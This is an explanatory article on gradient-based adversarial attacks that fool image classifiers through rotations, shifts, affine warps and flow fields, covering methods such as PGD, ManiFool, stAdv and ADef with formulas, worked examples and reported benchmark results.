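# Gradient-based adversarial attacks through differentiable image transformations

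## What is a parametric attack, and why use gradients to find one?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers that do very well on ordinary test pictures make mistakes when somebody deliberately alters a picture, even when the change is too slight for a person to notice or care about. A parametric attack produces such an alteration by taking a fixed transformation (a rotation, a warp, a change of colours, a new viewpoint in a 3D scene) and searching for settings that make the classifier fail. Engineers face the same search problem when they test how a camera system copes with a tilted or badly lit view. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran that search on a vision-based aircraft landing system, varying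 the contrast and rolling the camera by up to 30°.

### Losses, adversarial examples and pixel attacks

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a list of probabilities f(x), one per label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

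High loss is only a proxy for a wrong prediction. With ten labels, a loss above 2.3 guarantees an error, because the right label then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other label must have more. If the loss is below 0.69, the prediction must be correct. Between these values, whether the prediction is correct depends on how the other nine labels share the remaining probability.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with an imperceptible, non-random change that alters the prediction. Most research since then has studied pixel attacks, which add a small, separately chosen change to every pixel value and limit how far any value may move. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the common limit is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. In *Solving adversarial examples requires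 solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard network's accuracy falls from 94.78% on the untouched test images to 0% under attack at that limit.

To find the change, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss responds to each weight, can just as well compute how it responds to each pixel value. The list of those slopes is the gradient, and an attack that chooses its steps from it is a first-order attack. The standard one is projected gradient ascent, or PGD (the literature mostly says "descent", since going up the loss is going down its negative). If δ is the current change to the image, one step is

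δ_new = Π(δ + α · sign(dL/dx′)), with x′ = x + δ

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the result to the nearest allowed change. Here that just means clipping every entry to ±8/255. The sign appears because, when the limit applies to each value separately, moving every value by the same amount in its own uphill direction is the fastest way up. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that a typical image needed a median of three such steps to fool an undefended network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a limit of 4/255.

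### The parametric problem

A parametric attack keeps the loss and the uphill steps and changes what the attacker may vary. The problem is now to

maximise L(f(T(x; φ)), y) over φ in S.

For example, x could be a 32×32 photograph of a cat, and y the label "cat". The transformation T rotates the image about its centre and then shifts it. Its parameters φ are an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. S is the set of parameters the attacker may use, say angles between −30° and 30° and shifts between −3 and 3 pixels. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses these exact limits on CIFAR-10, where 3 pixels is roughly a tenth of the image's width. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) writes the same set as a box, [−30, 30] × [−3, 3]². The box form matters in practice because each parameter has its own limits regardless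 of the others. The worst case is the φ in S with the highest loss.

T sends the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

With θ = 30° and a shift of (3, −2), the pixel at (10, 0) lands at (11.66, 3). There is no pixel at x = 11.66, so a sampler, usually bilinear interpolation, computes the values at the whole-number positions.

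Provided that every stage of this is differentiable, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters follows from the chain rule. Write x′ = T(x; φ) for the transformed image. Then

dL/dφ = (dL/dx′)(dx′/dφ).

The first factor is the gradient a pixel attack would use, with one slope for each of the image's 3,072 values. The second is a table with 3,072 rows and three columns, showing how fast each value changes with the angle and the two shifts. Multiplying them gives three slopes, one for the angle and one for each shift. Suppose one value on the edge of the cat's ear brightens by 0.02 per degree of rotation, and the loss rises by 1.5 per unit of brightness there. That value contributes 0.03 per degree to the slope for the angle, which is the sum of the contributions from all 3,072 values. A flat patch of wall contributes nothing, however sensitive the classifier is to it, because rotating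 a flat patch does not change it.

The chain can be longer. In the landing system, a neural network locates the corners of the runway and a geometric solver uses them to compute the aircraft's position, so Theau and Ducoffe needed five factors to get from the position error back to the roll angle. Because the usual solver is not differentiable, they replaced it with one that is, after checking on 1,000 images that the two had similar typical errors.

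The uphill step looks much as before:

φ_new = Π_S(φ + α · dL/dφ)

If a step takes the angle to 33°, the projection Π_S resets it to 30° and leaves the shifts unchanged. Degrees and pixels are different units, so one step size for all three parameters would make little sense. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random point and took 200 steps, with each parameter's step size set to a hundredth of its range.

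To compute dL/dx′, the attacker needs the network's architecture and weights, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the white-box setting. Computing dx′/dφ also requires a differentiable version of T. Two cruder methods, grid search and worst-of-k, need only the classifier's outputs. Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, for 775 combinations. Worst-of-k draws k random settings from S and keeps the one with the highest loss. Because a higher loss does not always mean a misclassification, Barbany Mayor refined this selection to prefer settings that cause a misclassification and use the loss only to break ties.

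### Why a limit on pixels does not cover a rotation

An image can look almost the same after a change that is enormous when measured pixel by pixel. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of a one-pixel shift, and *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same point about small rotations. A network that withstands every attack limited to small pixel changes may therefore still be fooled by a small rotation.

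Suppose an image from MNIST, a benchmark of 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits, shows a "1" as a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on black. Shifting the stroke right by one pixel leaves it clearly a "1", but turns 20 pixels on the left edge from white to black and 20 on the right from black to white. Each of these pixels changes by the whole brightness range, about 32 times the 8/255 limit. The shift has a Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) of √40, or about 6.3, compared with 0.88 for a pixel attack that changes all 784 pixels by 8/255.

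Raising the limit on how much each pixel can change does not help much. A limit of half the brightness range already lets the attacker turn any image into uniform grey, and the shifted "1" needs the full range, which allows every possible image. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports user studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, which found that two images can have similar pixel values and still look different. It notes that earlier work had already shown that images can look alike even when their pixel values are far apart. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) applies one function to the colour of every pixel, and argues that such a change can be larger than a pixel attack's without becoming noticeable, because it keeps outlines and shading intact.

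Protection against one kind of attack does not always carry over to another. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network that had been trained on pixel attacks. It classified 98.65% of untouched digits correctly, but only 1.20% under a grid search over rotations and shifts. An ordinary network still classified 26.02% correctly under the same search.

### What the gradient saves

The usefulness of the gradient depends heavily on the number of parameters. Rotation and translation together have three parameters. A flow field, which gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, has 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 on a CIFAR-10 image. A pixel attack on the same image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072, one for each colour value.

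A grid search over 2,048 parameters is infeasible, because trying just two values for each would require 2^2048 combinations, a number with more than 600 digits. Finite differences, which estimate each slope from the loss at two nearby values, would need at least one extra run of the classifier per parameter at every step. Backpropagation computes all 2,048 slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is the main reason to use gradients.

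The case for gradients is much weaker with three parameters. Engstrom and colleagues' 200 gradient steps took 200 forward and 200 backward passes per image, while their grid search took 775 forward passes. Gradients therefore saved a modest amount of computation, but grid search needs no access to the weights. Gradients would still be attractive here if they reliably found the worst case, particularly for training, which runs the attack on every image repeatedly.

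### An attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack. Engineers want to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images for which no φ in S causes an error. Robust accuracy can't be lower than worst-case accuracy, because any image the attack breaks also counts against worst-case accuracy. It can be higher, because the search may miss a φ that causes an error, so a weak attack can make a network look safer than it is. For example, suppose a network gets 90 of 100 images right and some allowed rotation would break 80 of those. An attack that breaks only 50 of the 80 gives a robust accuracy of 40%, while the worst-case accuracy is 10%.

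Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Doldo and colleagues note that, for pixel attacks, checking every allowed change is computationally intractable in general. Evaluators therefore normally work with an upper bound on robustness, which a stronger attack tightens. Grid search over three parameters comes far closer to an exhaustive check, but it still leaves gaps. On the 775-point grid, neighbouring angles are 2° apart and neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart.

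Researchers trusted PGD mainly because of an experiment by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, points higher than everything near them, and an uphill search can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at different maxima, about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but the losses there were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. If nearly all the maxima are about equally high, it hardly matters which one the search reaches. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD, but conceded that PGD might have missed a few isolated, much higher maxima.

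Trust in PGD later needed some correction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a network is very confident. They re-tested more than 50 published models with a stronger set of attacks. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. PGD is still a decent baseline for pixel attacks. On ImageNet, Doldo and colleagues found that the plain fixed-step version typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy given by an ensemble that needs much more compute.

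All of that evidence comes from pixel space, where an attack has hundreds or thousands of values to adjust. Athalye and colleagues say that if random sampling there finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, it is a warning sign that something is wrong with the gradients. With rotations and shifts, this result is normal. Engstrom and colleagues found that their 200 gradient steps were weaker than ten random tries, and in 2026 Theau and Ducoffe found gradient search no better than random search on aircraft roll.

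## How does a gradient pass through a rotation or a translation?

A gradient can pass through a rotation only if the values the sampler computes between pixels change smoothly with the angle. The standard way to ensure this comes from *Spatial Transformer Networks*. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) designed it for a module that straightens and crops a picture before a classifier labels it, not for attacks.

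The spatial transformer module has three parts. A small localisation network takes the image and outputs transformation parameters. A grid generator turns the parameters into a list of positions in the image, one for each output pixel. A sampler then computes the image's value at each position. Training passes the gradient of the loss back through the sampler and the grid generator to the localisation network. On rotated MNIST digits, adding the module to a convolutional network cut the error rate from 1.2% to 0.7%.

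An attack needs only the grid generator and the sampler, because the attacker supplies the parameters directly.

### Working backwards from the output

The formulas for u′ and v′ given earlier map an input pixel to its new position. Code inverts them to compute, for each whole-number position in the output, which point of the input belongs there. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) points out that forward mapping can leave output pixels without a value. For example, doubling the width of a four-pixel row moves positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 2, 4 and 6, leaving no value at 1, 3 and 5.

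Solving the two formulas for the input position gives

u = (u′ − δu) cos θ + (v′ − δv) sin θ
v = −(u′ − δu) sin θ + (v′ − δv) cos θ

With a rotation of 30° and a shift of (3, −2), the output pixel at (12, 3) takes its value from the input position (10.29, −0.17).

Jaderberg and colleagues write this step as a matrix with two rows and three columns, multiplied by (u′, v′, 1). For a rotation and shift, the rows are

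(cos θ, sin θ, −δu cos θ − δv sin θ)
(−sin θ, cos θ, δu sin θ − δv cos θ)

The first two columns hold the rotation and the last column holds the offset. The matrix maps output positions to input positions, so filling in the forward rotation turns the image the wrong way. Positions in the paper run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other, so a shift of 3 pixels on a 32-pixel image becomes about 0.19.

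The input position responds to the angle in a simple way. With θ in radians,

du/dθ = v and dv/dθ = −u.

As the angle changes, the input position circles the centre of the image, and it moves faster the further out it is. At (10.29, −0.17), one more degree moves it by 0.18 pixels, almost entirely in the vertical direction. A position at the exact centre does not move at all. For the shifts,

du/dδu = −cos θ, dv/dδu = sin θ
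du/dδv = −sin θ, dv/dδv = −cos θ.

Without any rotation, shifting the picture one pixel to the right just means reading every value from one pixel further left.

### The slope of a bilinear sample

The position (10.29, −0.17) lies between four input pixels, and bilinear interpolation weights each of them by its closeness. If U(m, n) is the input value at the whole-number position (m, n), the sampled value is

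V = Σ U(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − n|),

where the sum runs over every pixel of the input. Any pixel that is at least one unit away, horizontally or vertically, has weight zero, so at most four terms survive. Let a be how far the position lies from the left column towards the right one, and b how far from the upper row towards the lower one, both between 0 and 1. Then

V = (1 − a)(1 − b) U00 + a(1 − b) U10 + (1 − a)b U01 + ab U11,

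with U00 and U10 the left and right pixels of the upper row, and U01 and U11 those of the lower row. Differentiating gives

dV/du = (1 − b)(U10 − U00) + b(U11 − U01)
dV/dv = (1 − a)(U01 − U00) + a(U11 − U10).

Only differences between neighbouring pixels remain. Combining them with the movement of the input position gives the slopes that the attack needs:

dV/dθ = v · dV/du − u · dV/dv
dV/dδu = −cos θ · dV/du + sin θ · dV/dv
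dV/dδv = −sin θ · dV/du − cos θ · dV/dv

Suppose the upper two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.5, and the lower two 0.4 and 0.9. At (10.29, −0.17), a is 0.29 and b is 0.83, so the sampled value is 0.50. It rises by 0.47 per pixel to the right and 0.26 per pixel downwards. One more degree of rotation therefore lowers the output pixel by 0.048, one more pixel of horizontal shift lowers it by 0.27, and one more pixel of vertical shift lowers it by 0.46. The chain rule combines these slopes across all output pixels and colour channels to give the slope of the loss with respect to the angle and each of the two shifts.

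This slope is exact but very local. As the angle goes from −30° to 30°, the input position of an output pixel 15 pixels from the centre travels along an arc almost 16 pixels long. At any one angle, the slope depends on at most four input pixels, so it doesn't reflect what lies two pixels further along the arc.

Rounding to the nearest pixel instead of interpolating would be worse still. Jaderberg and colleagues allow any sampler with a usable derivative, but a rounded value stays constant until the position crosses a halfway point and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

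### What lies outside the frame

Some output pixels take their value from positions outside the input. The bilinear sum includes only real pixels, so a position more than one pixel outside the image has value 0, which is black. Engstrom and colleagues also filled the empty space with black. In the one-pixel strip outside the image, the value fades from that of the edge pixel to black. The slope in this strip is steep where the edge pixel is bright, and the slope further out is zero.

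Rotation also pushes the corners of the picture out of the frame. To test whether this loss of content caused the mistakes, Engstrom and colleagues added enough black padding to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the enlarged images. Their CIFAR-10 network still classified only 6.55% of images correctly under a grid search. They also tried padding with a mirror image of the picture. Networks trained with one kind of padding lost a lot of accuracy when tested with the other, so an attack result applies only to the padding that the attack used.

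### A row of four pixels

One dimension is enough to show how the search goes wrong. Take a row of four pixels with values 0, 10, 2 and 8 at positions 0 to 3. Let the only parameter be the position p from which the sampler reads, limited to the range 0 to 3, and let the loss simply be the sampled value. Between pixels, the loss is a straight line:

| Position p | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 10 | +10 |
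| 1 to 2 | falls from 10 to 2 | −8 |
| 2 to 3 | rises from 2 to 8 | +6 |

A search starts at position 2.3, where the loss is 3.8 and the slope is +6. If each step is 0.03 times the slope, the search moves to 2.48, 2.66 and 2.84, then overshoots to 3.02, and the projection puts it back at 3, where the loss is 8. The highest loss, 10, is at position 1, but to reach it the search would first have to pass through a loss of 2. Every start above position 2 ends at a loss of 8, so a random start misses the worst case a third of the time.

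The loss has a kink at each interior pixel, where it has no single slope. The slope jumps from +10 to −8 at position 1 and from −8 to +6 at position 2. Jaderberg and colleagues use a subgradient at these points, a substitute slope that lies between those on either side. At position 2, the choice of slope determines which peak is reached, because +6 leads to the peak of 8 and −8 leads to the peak of 10. At a whole-number position, their published formula returns the pixel's own value, which is not always a sensible substitute. For example, it gives a uniformly white patch a slope of 1 rather than 0. Code that always pairs a position with the next pixel up gives the right-hand slope instead.

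This matters most for the untouched image, because without rotation or shift every input position falls exactly on a pixel. Starting from a random angle and shift avoids the problem.

Kinks also make it hard to stop at a peak. On a smooth hill, the slope and the steps shrink near the top, but here the slope stays at +10 or −8 right up to the peak. With the same step rule, a search that starts at 0.9, where the loss is 9, moves to 1.2, 0.96, 1.26, 1.02 and then 0.78. The loss is 9.84 after the fourth step and 7.8 after the fifth, so an attack that stops there and returns its last position would end with a lower loss than it started with.

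Interpolation leaves small ripples in a real attack's loss, rather than a zigzag of straight lines, because the attack adds up thousands of such samples after they have passed through a network.

### The first-order attack on rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues built their attack from an open-source spatial transformer. It starts at a random point and takes 200 projected gradient steps. Each step applies the current angle and shifts to the original image, not to the previous step's output, then backpropagates through the sampler and the grid to get the derivatives of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts. The limits on the angle and shifts are the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet images, which are 299 pixels wide, the shifts can be up to 24 pixels.

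*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, an earlier workshop paper by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues on the attack, gives the step size as 0.01 without tying it to each parameter's range. If that meant 0.01° and every step had that fixed length, 200 steps would cover only 2°. A hundredth of the range is 0.6° for the angle and 0.06 pixels for a shift, so 200 steps of that fixed length could cross the whole range twice.

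The later paper does not specify whether a step uses the gradient itself or only its sign, whether the search restarts from several random points, or whether it returns the last parameters or the best ones it found. The guide to the released CIFAR-10 code, MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, documents two ways to search for a rotation and shift, "random" and "grid", but no gradient version.

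Anyone who reruns the attack has to make these choices, and a weak result may partly reflect them. Engstrom and colleagues found large flat regions in the loss on MNIST. In these regions, a step proportional to the slope barely moves the parameters, while a step that uses only the slope's sign keeps its full length unless the slope is exactly zero. In the four-pixel row, keeping the best of three random starts would cut the chance of missing the worst case from one in three to one in 27.

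The choice of software also matters. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, one of its image-transformation functions does not backpropagate gradients into the transformation parameters. Such a function can rotate an image correctly but gives an attacker no gradient for the angle. The code for *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which borrows partly from the MadryLab release, rotates images with TensorFlow's built-in functions. It does not need gradients for the rotation because it searches at random or over a grid, and it uses gradients only for the pixel attacks it can add to the rotation.

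### ManiFool and the smallest fooling transformation

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) presents ManiFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest transformation that changes the label, rather than the one that gives the highest loss within fixed limits.

That requires a way to compare the size of a rotation with the size of a shift. All the transformed versions of an image form a surface in the space of pixel values, with one dimension for each parameter. Kanbak and colleagues measure a transformation by its geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along this surface from the original image to the transformed one. They divide this distance by the Euclidean norm of the original image's pixel values.

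The straight-line distance between the two images would be a poor measure because it can stop growing while the transformation continues. If a white "1" on black has a stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, the stroke no longer overlaps its original position after moving 3 pixels sideways, and moving it further does not increase the straight-line distance. The length of the path along the surface keeps growing by √40 for each pixel of shift, or 0.82 after division by the image's norm of √60.

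The search lowers a margin f, the classifier's score for the original label minus its score for a rival label. Each round has four stages:

1. Compute ∇f, the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels.
2. Find the direction along the surface that lowers f fastest, using u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f. Here u is a list of parameter changes and J is the table dx′/dφ, with one column per parameter.
3. Choose the step length that lowers f the most, and add a fraction of the previous step as momentum.
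4. Apply the resulting small transformation to the current image, and stop if the label has changed.

The product Jᵀ∇f is the ordinary chain-rule slope, the same kind of quantity that Engstrom and colleagues use. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects it for how strongly each parameter changes the image. Suppose one degree of rotation changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, one pixel of shift changes it by 5, and the two changes are at right angles in pixel space. The correction then divides the slope for the angle by 0.25 and the slope for the shift by 25. The direction of the step therefore does not depend on whether the angle is in degrees or radians, so this method does not need a separate step size for each parameter.

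Kanbak and colleagues use a matrix exponential to turn the parameter changes into a transformation. For a rotation of 0.1 radians, the exponential gives a pure rotation, whereas adding the change directly to the entries of the matrix would also enlarge the picture by 0.5%.

As written, the algorithm transforms the previous round's image in each round, which needs care in code because repeated interpolation blurs the image. Shifting the row 0, 10, 2, 8 by half a pixel gives 5, 6, 5, and a second half-pixel shift gives 5.5, 5.5, while a single shift of one pixel would have kept the 10 and the 2 intact. Combining the small transformations and applying the result to the original image avoids this problem. Engstrom and colleagues' attack always starts from the original.

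With more than two labels, ManiFool runs once for each of the most probable rival labels and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

### What ManiFool measured

Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest, an older method that searches a grid of transformations in order of increasing distance until it finds one that changes the label, so it is guaranteed to find the smallest fooling transformation on its grid. The test used 1,000 MNIST images and a network with two convolutional layers. The distances are averages, and the times are for one image on a server without a graphics processor.

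| Transformations | ManiFool distance | Manitest distance | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotations and shifts | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Rotations, scaling and shifts | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's distances were 1% to 9% too long. A distance of 1.68 is about two pixels of sideways shift for the "1" with the 3-pixel stroke.

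Manitest becomes too slow as the number of parameters grows, so Kanbak and colleagues used only ManiFool on larger networks. Using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they found that among networks of the same design, deeper ones took larger transformations to fool. Depth alone did not explain the differences between designs, since ResNet-18 has more layers than VGG-16 but was easier to fool.

They also continued training a CIFAR-10 network on ManiFool's fooling images. After one extra pass through the training data, the average distance needed to fool it with affine transformations rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass with random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55, and one with unmodified images left it at 1.10. ManiFool computed these distances, so part of the gain could come from the network becoming harder for ManiFool to search. But the network also made far fewer mistakes on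 random transformations, a result that does not depend on ManiFool's search. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.6%.

Engstrom and colleagues found many local maxima in the loss, so they object that nobody knows how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search. They also consider its distance harder to interpret than a limit in degrees and pixels. The comparison with Manitest answers the first objection only for one small MNIST network and transformations with at most four parameters. Even there, it gives only averages, which could hide a few images on which ManiFool missed a much smaller transformation. The objection remains unanswered for ImageNet and for transformations with more parameters. ManiFool's distances tend to make networks look more robust than they are, as does robust accuracy measured with a weak attack.

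ManiFool's good results on MNIST are compatible with the weak results of Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack. ManiFool starts at the original image and only has to reach the nearest point where the label changes. Finding the highest loss anywhere in a box that spans 60° of rotation is harder. Overestimating the average distance by a few percent is also a milder failure than missing an error altogether.

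### Six parameters instead of three

An affine transformation adds stretching and skewing to rotation and translation. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, let the attack change all six entries of the matrix that maps output positions to input positions:

u = (1 + w11) u′ + w12 v′ + w13
v = w21 u′ + (1 + w22) v′ + w23

When every w is zero, the image is unchanged. The entries w13 and w23 shift the image, and the other four rotate, stretch and skew it. The slopes are even simpler than for a rotation: u′ · dV/du for w11, v′ · dV/du for w12, and dV/du for w13. The slopes for the second row are the same, with dV/dv in place of dV/du.

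Sun and colleagues specify the step rule that Engstrom and colleagues leave unspecified. Each step changes every entry by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its slope, then clips the entry to between −ε and ε.

Using one limit for all six entries is convenient, but it does not correspond exactly to a limit on the angle. A pure rotation by 30° requires w12 and w21 to have magnitudes of 0.5 and opposite signs. If both can reach 0.5 independently, and w11 and w22 can fall to −0.5, the attack can also produce a matrix that samples every output pixel from a single line in the input.

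Sun and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on MNIST, which allows pure rotations up to about 17°, and to 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit allows w11 = w22 = −1 with everything else at zero, which gives every output pixel the value of the central point and turns the picture into a single flat colour that no classifier could label. The worst case within that limit is therefore meaningless as a test. Sun and colleagues control the strength of the attack through the number of steps, so their accuracy figures measure how much damage the search does in that many steps.

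Subtracting each pixel's output position from its input position gives its displacement. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* does this to convert an affine matrix into a motion field, in which all the displacements still depend only on the matrix's six numbers.

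## How do attacks warp an image with a flow field?

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the affine matrix with a separate displacement for each pixel, which the attacker chooses. The paper's attack, stAdv, fools undefended networks on nearly every image, and most later flow-field attacks build on it or are compared with it.

### The stAdv objective

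Each output pixel i, at (u′, v′), has a flow vector (Δu, Δv) that points to the place in the input from which the pixel takes its value:

u = u′ + Δu
v = v′ + Δv

Bilinear interpolation again gives the value V at (u, v). The derivative of the loss with respect to one displacement is the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel's value, times dV/du or dV/dv. Each displacement affects only one pixel, so this doesn't require a sum over the whole image, as it does for a rotation angle.

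stAdv is a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and tries to make the network output it. The attacker minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow

where L_adv measures how far the network is from outputting t, L_flow measures how uneven the flow is, and τ sets the balance between them. Xiao and colleagues used τ = 0.05 in their main experiments.

L_adv is a margin between logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities in its last step. With g_i for the logit of label i,

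L_adv = max(max over i ≠ t of g_i − g_t, κ).

If "cat" has a logit of 7 and the target "truck" has 3, the margin is 4. The outer maximum stops L_adv from falling below κ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0. Once the logit for "truck" reaches that of "cat", L_adv is constant and only the smoothness penalty still changes the flow. The search therefore settles close to the point where the label changes. Like ManiFool, it looks for a change that only just fools the network rather than one that maximizes the loss.

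Xiao and colleagues minimised the objective with L-BFGS, a solver that estimates the objective's curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. A backtracking line search then starts with a long step and shortens it until the objective falls enough.

### What the smoothness penalty costs

The penalty is the total variation of the flow:

L_flow = Σ over pixels p, Σ over neighbours q of p, √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

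The double sum counts every neighbouring pair twice, once from each side. For three pixels in a row, it works out as follows:

| Displacements | Differences between neighbours | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.4) | 0 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0), (0.25, 0), (0.5, 0) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 |
| (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

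With τ = 0.05, the penalty in the last row adds 0.1 to the objective, so moving the middle pixel alone lowers the objective only if it reduces the margin by more than 0.1. Shifting all three pixels together adds no penalty. The two middle rows have the same penalty because total variation is the same for one abrupt jump and a gradual stretch.

stAdv penalises rotations heavily. When an image turns by 10°, the displacements of any two neighbouring pixels differ by 2 sin 5°, or 0.17 pixels. A 32×32 image has 1,984 neighbouring pairs, and the penalty counts each pair twice, so it comes to about 690. With a weight of 0.05, this adds about 35 to the objective. For comparison, a logit margin of 10 means that the network assigns one label 22,000 times the probability of the other. stAdv is therefore unlikely to produce a rotation, however natural it would look.

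Another penalty, bending energy, does not penalize rotations. It adds up the squared second derivatives of the displacement field, which are zero for any affine transformation, including a rotation. *AutoFFS* (2026), a method for planning facial surgery, uses bending energy as one of its penalties when it deforms a scan until several classifiers assign it to a chosen class.

### How often stAdv succeeds

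The success rates are for targeted attacks on undefended networks:

| Network | Accuracy on untouched images | stAdv success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| MNIST model B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| MNIST model C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 93.16% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10 wide ResNet-34 | 95.82% | 98.84% |

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, later measured 100% for stAdv on five ImageNet networks, two of them transformers.

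Xiao and colleagues also tested stAdv on networks trained on pixel attacks. Across three training methods, stAdv examples fooled the MNIST networks 28% to 50% of the time and the CIFAR-10 networks 30% to 49%. Two pixel attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. However, they appear to have made the examples using the undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones, which is easier to defend against than a direct attack.

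In one experiment, blurring images by averaging each 3×3 block of pixels before classification restored accuracy on stAdv examples to between 45% and 80%. But stAdv succeeded almost every time when it attacked the network with the averaging step included.

stAdv's advantage over pixel attacks also disappeared in a later comparison. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) wrote their own version of stAdv and ran it on three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. It fooled them 30%, 27% and 74% of the time, compared with 66%, 68% and 91% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a pixel attack that Xiao and colleagues had also used. The ranking evidently depends on the networks and on each attack's setup.

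### Whether people notice

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original photograph next to its stAdv version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the stAdv version in 47.01% of trials (± 1.96 points). A rate of 50% would mean the two looked equally realistic.

Two later studies gave people more time and asked whether the images were the same. With no time limit, participants in the study by Aydin and colleagues judged 50.51% of stAdv images to be the same as the original, compared with 87.01% for pairs that really were identical. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants had 100 seconds per image and could zoom in, and they marked more than 90% of stAdv images as altered. Both groups were promoting rival attacks and used only 10 and 50 photographs. Still, the three results together suggest that a stAdv image looks like a plausible photograph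 at a glance, but that a careful viewer with the original beside it can often find the distortion.

### ADef: repeated linear approximations

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, look for a small deformation directly. Let f be the logit of a candidate wrong label minus the logit of the correct one, so that f is negative while the network is right. For each pixel, compute the slope s of f with respect to that pixel's displacement. If f were exactly linear, the flow with the smallest sum of squared displacements that brings f up to zero would be

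displacement of pixel i = −f · s_i / Σ|s|²,

where the sum runs over all pixels.

Suppose only two pixels affect f, each can move only sideways, and their slopes are 3 and 1. If f = −2, the displacements are 2 × 3/10 = 0.6 and 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. Together they raise f by 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2, which brings it to 0.

Because f is not linear, one such step rarely changes the label. ADef therefore warps the image, recomputes the slopes on the warped image and repeats until the label changes. In each round it can compare several wrong labels and pick the one that needs the smallest displacement. ADef smooths the flow with a Gaussian filter instead of a smoothness penalty, then rescales the result so that it still solves the linear equation.

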